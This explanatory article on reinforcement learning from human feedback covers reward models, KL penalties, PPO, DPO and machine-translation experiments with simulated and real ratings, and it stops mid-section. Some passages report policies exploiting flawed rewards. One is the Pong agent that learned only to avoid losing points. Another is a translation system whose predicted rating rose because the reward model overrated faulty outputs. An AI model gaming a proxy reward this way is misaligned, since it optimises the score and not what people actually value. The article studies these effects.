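# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from translation and summarisation to general instruction following

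## How human judgments become a training signal for text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward derived from people's judgments. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the programs behind chat assistants, after a much larger stage of training on ordinary text (pretraining). It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, hardly anyone could write a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. Researchers first used RLHF on text for single tasks, translation and then summarisation, and later for assistants that take any request.

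### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given an input x, such as a news article, and the output so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the output and repeats. The probability of a whole output y is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

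In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, observed that a language model is already a policy. The input x is the situation, the output y is the action, and the policy π(y|x) is the model's probability distribution over outputs for that input. Training on rewards shifts probability towards outputs that receive higher rewards.

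The older way to adapt a pretrained model to a task is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate example outputs. In translation and summarisation, these examples are human-written translations or summaries, called references. Training adjusts the model to make each reference more probable, token by token.

Training a model to imitate human text works well up to a point, but similarity to human text is only loosely tied to quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the training loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and harmlessly choosing one synonym over another. It also rewards the model for imitating careless references along with good ones. Training also differs from use, because in training the model always continues text written by humans, while in use it continues its own text, including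 its mistakes.

### What overlap scores miss

The standard automatic scores have the same weakness, because they also measure likeness to a reference. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures the share of the output's word sequences (normally one to four words long) that also occur in the reference, and lowers the result if the output is too short. ROUGE, a family of scores for summarisation, counts matching sequences in a similar way, often as a share of those in the reference.

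Suppose the reference is "The committee put off the vote until Friday". One system correctly writes "Members postponed the ballot to Friday". Another writes "The committee put off the vote until Monday", which gets the day wrong, the only detail most readers need. The wrong version shares with the reference seven of its eight words, six of its seven word pairs, five of its six three-word sequences and four of its five four-word sequences, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct paraphrase shares two words and no word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero without the smoothing that some implementations add.

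How much this matters in practice is less settled than the example suggests. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), a report on the annual WMT competition for translation metrics, had the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". It favoured learned metrics, neural networks such as COMET that developers train on human quality scores to grade translations. Three years later, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) partly reversed that ranking. It measured how often each metric agreed with a rater about which of two translations of the same passage was better, or whether they tied. (A rater is any person who judges outputs, for training or for evaluation.) BLEU scored 0.543, slightly above the 2022 version of COMET at 0.539, and the best metric scored 0.558. BLEU did less well at ranking whole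 systems, scoring 0.770 against 0.849 for the language model GPT-4.1 acting as judge. The organisers had chosen hard, long passages and a wide spread of languages, and they had no firm explanation for the result.

Overlap scores therefore have some value as measurements, at least compared with the alternatives. As training targets, they also have the problem that they agree less with human judgments as outputs improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their imitation-trained models, but on about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when both summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

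### Ratings, comparisons and bandit feedback

A reward based on human judgments can use ratings or comparisons. To give a rating, a person scores one output on a scale, say from 1 to 5. To make a comparison, they say which of two or more outputs is better.

Bandit feedback is a score for the one output shown, with no correct answer and no scores for the alternatives. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, who learns only what the chosen machine paid. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) argues that it is unrealistic to expect richer feedback from users of a chatbot or a commercial translation system. For example, a customer may give a bad translation one star but will not write a better translation.

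Researchers have long disagreed about whether ratings or comparisons make the better signal, and the evidence is mixed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores when judging short clips of simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text in early trials. But in translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that 5-point ratings and pairwise preferences were about equally reliable, and that the ratings were easier to learn from. The 2020 paper gives agreement between raters as 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers calculated these figures after filtering the two sets of data differently: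 they dropped inconsistent raters from the first and outputs with widely varying judgments from the second. The better choice probably depends on the task. Raters can check a translation against its source text, which may make it easier to score consistently than a clip of a hopping robot.

The large summarisation projects and their successors settled on comparisons, and the mathematics below is theirs.

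### From comparisons to a reward model

People cannot judge every output that training requires. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs to train each policy, while their style tasks needed only about 5,000 human comparisons. Developers therefore train a reward model on human judgments to give any output a single score. They usually make one by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

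A comparison contains no number, though, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each output a strength exp(r), where r is its score, and let its chance of winning be its share of the total strength:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression in the difference alone:

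P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues likened the formula to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' points to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

The best scores are those that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Since the probability of many independent choices is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the training procedure can minimise one simple term per comparison:

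loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.73. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large. The rule is almost the same with more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four outputs, and computed the predicted probability of the winner by dividing its strength (the exponential of its score) by the sum of all four strengths.

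Under this rule, only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choices as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers fix it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the references averaged zero. The rule also assumes that one scale underlies everyone's choices. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, each gap is 1, so the gap from A to C must be 2 and A must beat C with probability 0.88. But raters disagree with each other, contradict themselves and make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for the mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps a single wrong click from distorting the scores too much.

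### The penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as high as it can. The trouble is that the reward model has seen only a narrow range of outputs, and its scores mean little outside that range. So the objective includes a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy departs from its starting model. Writing ρ for the starting model, the full reward for an output is:

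R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

If the policy has doubled an output's probability, the deduction is β times log 2, or 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger β penalises divergence more. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable and discourages it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, where raters judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

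This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a new training method. Define a distribution q that reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward:

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With some algebra, the average of R becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the policy that maximises the average of R.

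Suppose an input has just two possible outputs. The starting model gives the worse one a probability of 0.9 and the better one 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the better output's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74, while the other's stays at 0.9, so the better output's probability rises to about 0.45. At β = 0.25, its weight is 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46 and its probability about 0.86. At β = 0.5, always choosing the better output would score lower on this objective than leaving the starting model unchanged. The reward would be 1 and the penalty 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, for a net −0.15, compared with 0.1 for the starting model.

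Because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, an output that the starting model would almost never write needs a very large reward before the policy writes it. The result therefore depends a good deal on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

### PPO, best-of-N and DPO

Nobody can compute q directly for real text, because Z(x) sums over every possible output. With the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Ziegler and colleagues used, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible outputs 48 tokens long. Developers therefore use other methods to approach the optimum.

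The summarisation and InstructGPT work used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a batch of outputs, and the reward model scores each finished output. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in outputs that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. It is called "proximal" because it limits how much any one update can gain by moving the policy further from where it started.

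Best-of-N draws N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so the extra computation happens at every use instead of during training. In the two-output example, six draws would include the better output 47% of the time and nineteen draws 86%, close to the two optima above.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It turns the formula for q around, so that the reward becomes β log(π/ρ) plus a term in Z(x). That term is the same for both outputs in a comparison and cancels from the difference, which leaves the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores:

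loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)))

In the example at β = 0.5, the probability of the better output rose from 0.1 to 0.45 and that of the worse fell from 0.9 to 0.55. The difference inside the brackets is therefore 1, the original gap in reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's advantages.

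### From robots and Atari games to text

The combination of a reward model, comparisons and modern neural networks came from work outside language. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the score. Raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds a pair. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards while raters compared new pairs of clips and the reward model was continually refitted to their answers.

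On eight robot tasks, the method used 700 comparisons and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method learned a good deal on most of them but failed to pass the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result from human raters comes from a single run, while the curves shown for comparison average several runs.

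In the most quoted result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright, using 900 human comparisons made in under an hour. There was no reward function for this behaviour to compare against. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result shows what the method can do with attentive raters who know the goal.

One failure in the same experiments later recurred with text. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy trained to maximise that reward learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on without end.

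In 2017, researchers trained a translation system on BLEU scores altered to imitate human error, and others used real human judgments in 2018, according to Ziegler and colleagues. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the comparison method to pretrained language models, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues scaled up the summarisation work in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to train InstructGPT for whatever tasks its customers requested.

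## Simulated feedback: the first translation experiments

Translation was a natural place to start because a bilingual reader can rate a sentence far faster, and so much more cheaply, than a professional can translate it. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that some websites could collect such ratings for free. Facebook, for example, already let users give its machine translations one to five stars. The researchers hoped that cheap ratings would help with languages that developers had ignored for lack of translated text.

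Translation also suited researchers who had no ratings yet, because they had large collections of sentences with reference translations. They could hide the reference from the system, score its output against the reference with a metric such as BLEU, and give the system only the score. All the experiments in this section trained systems on computed scores rather than real ratings.

### One sentence, one translation, one score

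Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) set out the protocol in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, which they first presented in 2015. In each round the system is given a sentence, samples one translation from its current distribution, receives the loss for that translation and adjusts its weights. The loss was 1 − BLEU, so a perfect match with the hidden reference gave a loss of zero.

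Their system was of the older statistical kind, which assembles translations from a table of phrase pairs. It listed 5,000 candidates for each sentence, and the learner only adjusted the 15 weights that ranked them. Each candidate y has 15 features φ(y), such as how probable a language model finds it. After each score, the weights w change as follows:

new w = w − γ Δ(y) (φ(y) − average φ)

Here γ sets the step size, Δ(y) is the loss, and the average is over all candidates, weighted by their current probabilities. A bad translation moves the model's weights away from the features that distinguish it from the average candidate. If the translation is perfect, the loss is zero and the weights don't change.

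The test was to adapt a French–English system from speeches in the European Parliament to news commentary. BLEU rose from 0.258 to 0.271, while a system tuned on news references reached 0.285, so learning from scores alone closed a little under half of the gap. But the learner went through 43,194 sentences 100 times, using more than four million scores, which is more than any panel of raters could supply.

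Another method compared two translations of each sentence, one from the current weights and one from slightly altered weights. It reached 0.273 and learned more smoothly, but it needed two judgments per sentence, and Sokolov and colleagues doubted that users would always provide the second. They also warned readers not to expect scores to beat references, since the method was for cases where no references exist.

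### The policy gradient and its baseline

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the protocol to neural networks, which have millions of weights instead of 15 and build a translation token by token instead of choosing one from a list.

Like Nguyen and colleagues, Kreutzer's group used the policy gradient, the basic method from which PPO descends. The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y|x) R(y) over all possible translations y. The gradient of this sum is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, it can be written as an average over the policy's own outputs:

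∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

A program can estimate an average from even one sample. It samples a translation, finds the parameter change that would make that translation more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. The reward can come from any source, including BLEU or a star rating, because the method doesn't require the reward's derivative.

An estimate from one sample is very noisy, though. If rewards run from 0 to 1, each update makes the sampled translation more probable even when it is bad, and good translations win only because they get a harder push. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to expect:

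∇J = E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

This leaves the average unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero.

Suppose a single parameter decides between two translations with rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and the policy picks each half the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better translation and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, the update is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 after the better translation and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 after the worse. The average update is 0.05, but half of the steps make the worse translation more likely. With a baseline of 0.6, the update is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after the better translation and (−0.1) × (−0.5) = 0.05 after the worse, so every step makes the better translation more likely.

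Kreutzer and colleagues used the running average of past rewards as their baseline. They started with a French–English system trained on parliamentary speeches and adapted it to two new domains. On a scale of 0 to 100, BLEU rose from 27.20 to 31.28 on news commentary and from 24.35 to 30.24 on TED talks. Without the baseline, the gains were 2.89 and 4.18 points instead of 4.08 and 5.89. The best news result used about 755,000 scores, far fewer than in the 2015 experiment but nearly 19 for every sentence in the training set.

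Further training on the news references did better, reaching 33.31 BLEU, but it lowered the system's score on parliamentary speeches from 31.81 to 27.14, compared with 29.88 after learning from scores. The researchers also tried comparisons, pairing an ordinary sample with one deliberately worsened at a random word. Learning from these pairs gained at most 1.79 points on news and almost nothing on TED talks, although it used far fewer examples.

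### Imitating human raters

In these experiments the learner received the exact score it was meant to improve. People give less exact feedback, and Nguyen and colleagues set out to measure how much that matters.

Their algorithm, advantage actor-critic, replaces the running average with a learned baseline. A second network, the critic, reads the source sentence and the translation so far and predicts the final score, V. The update then treats each token separately:

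Σ (R(y) − V(x, y before t)) ∇log π(y at t | x, y before t), summed over positions t

If a translation starts badly, the critic predicts a low score, so a low final score penalises the later tokens less. After each translation, the program updates both networks, training the critic to reduce its squared error. An earlier design, in which the critic estimated the value of every possible next word, had given poor results. It had worked for other researchers, but their critic had access to the reference translation and received a reward after every word.

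The researchers then distorted the score s, a sentence-level BLEU between 0 and 1, in three ways before passing it to the learner. The first imitates a coarse scale by rounding:

s′ = round(g s) / g

With g = 5 there are six possible scores, and 0.37 rounds to 0.4. With g = 1 there are only two possible scores, like a thumbs up or down.

The second adds random noise. To make this realistic, they took 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had each rated from 0 to 100, and measured how far individual ratings strayed from the average. Raters agreed on very good and very bad translations and disagreed about those in between, where an average of 50 could easily hide ratings of 20 and 80. The distorted score follows a normal distribution:

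s′ ~ Normal(s, λ σ(s)²), with σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 below 50 and 67 − 0.67s from 50 up

At λ = 1 the noise matches that of the crowd workers, and at λ = 5 its variance is five times as large.

The third distortion covers raters who are consistently harsh or generous:

s′ = s^ρ

The rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and generous when it is below 1. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.008 at ρ = 4 and 0.55 at ρ = 0.5.

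The experiments used transcripts of TED talks. For German–English, the system first learned from 186,000 sentences with reference translations and then from scores on 167,000 sentences. For Chinese–English, the numbers were 190,000 and 165,000. More than 95% of the sentences in the second stage had already appeared in the first, so gains on them mostly measure how well the system corrected its earlier attempts. Separate test sets of 9,100 and 7,400 sentences measured whether the improvement carried over to new text.

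With undistorted scores and a single pass, the average sentence-level BLEU of the sampled translations rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. On the test sets, BLEU rose by 1.82 and 0.86. An equal amount of further training on references gained 1.48 and 1.18, so training on scores was more effective for German and less effective for Chinese. When the researchers cut the first stage to a single pass, which left a much weaker starting system, training on references gained clearly more on both test sets (3.94 points against 1.61 for German).

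Coarse scales did little harm. Six levels worked as well as exact scores, and even two levels gave a gain of at least one point in sentence-level BLEU. Skew had little effect until it became extreme. At ρ = 4, the Chinese–English gain fell by 35%. Noise was the most damaging. A fifth of the crowd workers' variance caused no loss, but the full amount reduced the gain by about 30%.

This is good evidence that the algorithm can learn from imprecise ratings. It does not show that real ratings measure quality, because the simulated rater is correct by construction. Rounding and skew never put a worse translation above a better one, and the noise averages out over many ratings. A real rater may reliably prefer a fluent mistranslation to a clumsy but accurate one, and more ratings of that kind would only reinforce the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated noise depended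 only on the score, while real disagreement probably depends on the sentence as well. A later study of eBay shoppers' star ratings examined how useful real users' ratings are.

### The 2017 shared task

The same year, Amazon and Heidelberg University organised a public competition at WMT, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Entrants had to adapt a German–English system, trained mostly on news and parliamentary text, to Amazon's product descriptions. A server sent out one sentence, accepted one translation and returned a sentence-level BLEU score before releasing the next sentence. After a development phase with 40,000 sentences, the main phase had 1,297,974, each seen once.

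The references were harder to match than usual. Amazon's editors had rewritten translations to help customers, correcting typos and dropping irrelevant details, so an accurate literal translation could score badly. About half of the sentence pairs had been translated from English into German but were used in the opposite direction, which added more noise.

The organisers supplied static systems that ignored the scores, for comparison with learners built on the Heidelberg methods. Two outside teams entered. LIMSI, a French laboratory, trained a model to predict the score of each candidate translation, then used a bandit algorithm to choose between its original and adapted systems for each sentence. The University of Maryland entered a reinforcement learner like that of Nguyen and colleagues and a system that adapted to the new domain by selecting its training data.

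Maryland's data-selection system earned the highest total reward among completed runs, without learning from the scores during the run. In *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) describe training one language model on German product sentences and another on the general text, then keeping the general sentences that most resembled product text. Training on this selection raised BLEU by about 1.5 points. Adding reinforcement learning initially lowered it by about 3 points, because the system had to try out uncertain translations, and it took around 40,000 scored sentences to recover. Their reinforcement learning run on the main server did not finish because of a bug.

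One of the Heidelberg neural learners came second. Its average reward per sentence, calculated from the totals, was 0.183, compared with 0.191 for the winner and 0.171 for the same neural system without learning. Copying the German source earned 0.050. A system trained on the hidden reference translations of the same sentences averaged 0.601.

So learning from more than a million scores raised the average by about 7%. The other learners did worse. Four finished below their static counterparts of the same type, including one with the running-average baseline that had helped Kreutzer and colleagues. The totals are a severe test because they include every poor translation a system tried while learning, and several learners did improve during the run. But on a fixed set of sentences repeated throughout the run, the average sentence-level score, which the server used as the reward, sometimes kept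 rising while the closely related BLEU score for the whole set fell.

### Higher BLEU without better translations

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a large neural translation system that was trained on reference translations and then refined with reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text, and takes the smaller result. The system sampled 15 translations of each sentence and used their average reward as the baseline. This was not bandit feedback, because the references stayed available and the developers continued to train on them in a small proportion.

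Reinforcement learning raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 but lowered English–German BLEU from 24.67 to 24.60. The developers then combined eight English–French models and had people rate 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82, so the system still had room to improve.

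The developers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU might not match what people value. They did not settle on one, but they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) provides contrary evidence from a related method, which draws up to 100 translations per sentence and shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU. It also used reference translations throughout. On Chinese–English, it raised BLEU by 5 to 7 points on most test sets. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the BLEU-trained version about 54% of the time and the original about 23%, and judged the rest equal.

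The two results are compatible if large gains in BLEU usually reflect better translations and small gains often do not. That seems the most likely explanation, though 500 ratings and 100 comparisons on different language pairs cannot establish it. Either way, raising BLEU does not show that an algorithm can please people. Some later work used learned translation metrics as rewards instead of BLEU.

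### Did the reward matter at all?

By 2018 reinforcement learning had a mixed reputation in translation. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called it effective but unstable in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, and used it to set a new record on a standard Chinese–English test. A more basic objection followed, that the gains might have nothing to do with the reward.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated an ordinary training run with BLEU rewards and saw the test score rise from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

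They suspected a "peakiness effect". A policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and a positive reward makes those tokens even more likely. With a constant reward, the updates should cancel out on average, since the average of ∇log π is zero. But that average combines many small steps towards likely tokens with a few large steps towards rare ones, and a short training run may hardly ever sample the rare ones. The distribution therefore sharpens around tokens that were already likely, which can raise BLEU without the model learning anything about translation.

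To test how much a useful reward could help, Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for all others. If the correct token started in second place, it became the most likely within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, it did not, and from lower positions its probability barely changed even after a million steps. In their real translation system, about half of the correct tokens that were not already in first place ranked fourth or lower. They concluded that reinforcement learning could improve a system only where it was already nearly right.

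This also casts some doubt on the results of Nguyen and colleagues. Their main measure was the quality of randomly sampled translations, and a sharper distribution gives better samples even if the model's most likely translation never changes. They did not try a constant reward, but their critic would have learned to predict and cancel one, so sharpening probably explains only part of the gain.

Kreutzer returned to the question in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021). The earlier test had drawn its sentences from the same data the model had already learned from, so it had little left to learn. The new experiments used German-to-English translation of TED talks, starting from a model trained either on TED talks or on general text such as news. The rewards were again BLEU scores. The table gives BLEU on the test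 set.

| Training | Model trained on TED talks | Model trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text hardly anything made a difference, which fits the first half of the objection. On unfamiliar text the reward clearly mattered, since a constant reward gained nothing while BLEU with a baseline gained more than 4 points. Sharpening cannot explain this gain, because the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method in the comparison. Drawing more varied samples also raised more correct tokens from the lowest ranks, so training could move low-ranked tokens up. Ordinary training on the TED references still did best, at 29.38.

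The constant-reward result of Choshen and colleagues therefore does not generalise to new domains, where the case for learning from ratings was always strongest. Their point about the starting model is better supported. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that all of these methods would fail if training started from scratch, because an untrained model would never produce a translation that earned any reward.

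## Real ratings in small numbers: shoppers, students and crowd workers

Experiments with simulated ratings could test whether an algorithm copes with noise, but not whether real people's ratings measure quality. In 2018 and 2019, three studies trained systems on judgments from eBay shoppers, university students and paid crowd workers. The eBay study had by far the most ratings, 148,000, but benefited least from them.

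### Star ratings from eBay

eBay translates product titles from English into Spanish. Visitors to its Spanish site could hover over a title to see the original, and a row of five stars then invited them to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, which the researchers averaged. Half of the titles had five stars.

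To check the ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, following written instructions for each number of stars. The rank correlation between their averages and the shoppers' was −0.05, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Three more annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and, by majority vote, agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones.

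The experts' ratings were also imperfect. Their agreement with each other was only 0.12 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This measure treats 4 stars against 5 as the same disagreement as 1 against 5, so it understates how close the experts were, but noise in their scores would still pull any correlation towards zero. In one published example, a title lists three varieties of bean, yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the green variety. The experts gave it an average of 4.66 stars and the other annotators called the shoppers' one-star rating incorrect, although the shoppers' rating was arguably more justified.

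Still, shoppers' star ratings could reflect many things besides the translation. eBay never told shoppers what each rating meant. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the product photo, the product itself, satisfaction with the purchase and even malice influenced the ratings. Thumbs-up buttons in chat assistants raise similar doubts.

### Training on the stars

The researchers had to train offline, on stored ratings of another system's translations, because a shop does not want to test half-trained systems on its customers. Their main method maximised this average over the stored translations:

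average of Δ(y) p̄(y|x), with p̄(y|x) = p(y|x) / (sum of p over the batch)

Here Δ(y) is the reward from the star ratings, and a batch is the group of stored translations that the program processes together. Because of the division, one translation's share can grow only if another's shrinks, so the rewards determine which ones gain. Otherwise, the model could raise the average by making every stored translation more probable, good or bad.

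The starting model had been trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles, and scored 28.38 BLEU. After further training on the star ratings, it scored 28.19. The researchers then shuffled the ratings randomly among the translations and repeated the training. The model scored 28.19 again, so the real ratings helped no more than random ones.

Adding a reward model did not help. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.10 with star ratings outside its training data, compared with 0.87 for a similar model trained on simulated BLEU scores. The system trained with it averaged 28.41 BLEU over two runs, practically the same as at the start. The predicted rating of the system's translations rose by 1.49 points from 53.93, but only because the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

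The training method worked with simulated scores. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the stars with scores computed from reference translations for 62,162 titles, BLEU rose to 30.19. Shuffling those scores brought it back down to 28.20. Unlike the stars, the simulated scores were also for the starting model's own translations instead of another system's, and they were not bunched at the top of the scale. Even so, the simplest explanation for the failure is that the stars carried very little information about quality.

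### What the logs were good for

The same logs became valuable when the researchers ignored the ratings and treated the stored translations as references. They trained the model to imitate these translations and rewarded it for BLEU overlap with them.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Shuffled star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Imitating all stored translations | 34.47 |
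| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant, so choosing the five-star translations was no better than choosing at random. The gain came from training on the translations, regardless of their ratings. eBay's production system, which was already good at product titles, had produced them, and the new model learned the vocabulary and clipped style of the titles by copying its output.

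The researchers had more success with clicks, which shoppers made without meaning to rate anything. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. A click on a title suggested that it matched what the shopper wanted. The researchers discarded 85% of the records, including those where the product hardly matched the translated query, which left 164,065 clicked titles with their queries.

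Shoppers' clicks determined which titles were used, but the reward depended on the words in their queries. Each word in a translation earned 1 if it matched a word in the shopper's query, allowing for small spelling differences, and 0 if not. For example, one shopper looking for a bicycle lock typed "candado bicicleta". eBay translated "candado" as "lock", found a lock, and translated "lock" back as "cerradura", which usually means a lock built into a door. The translated title therefore contained only one of the two query words, and the reward would favour a translation with "candado".

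On its own, this reward would have taught the system to write only query words, so Kreutzer and colleagues combined it with imitation of the stored titles. Imitation alone raised query recall, the share of query words that appear in the translated title, from 46% to 63%. Adding the reward raised it to 68%, above the production system's 65%, but raised BLEU only from 34.39 to 34.52.

This was a real but narrow success, because a query shows which words a Spanish shopper would use for the product but gives the system no information about the rest of the title. In one title, the trained system correctly chose "brochas" for make-up brushes but translated "foundation", the make-up, as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

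### Students rate TED talks

After the eBay result, Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler tried to find out how to collect more reliable judgments. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, they took 400 sentences from German TED talks, each with two English translations, one from a general system and one from a system adapted to TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the pairs, with the option of no preference. All were fluent in both languages. A quarter of the items came up twice to measure each rater's consistency.

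Agreement between raters was almost the same for the two tasks: 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on Krippendorff's alpha, which is scaled like kappa. But some of the disagreement over ratings came from raters using the scale differently, which is easy to correct:

normalised score = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

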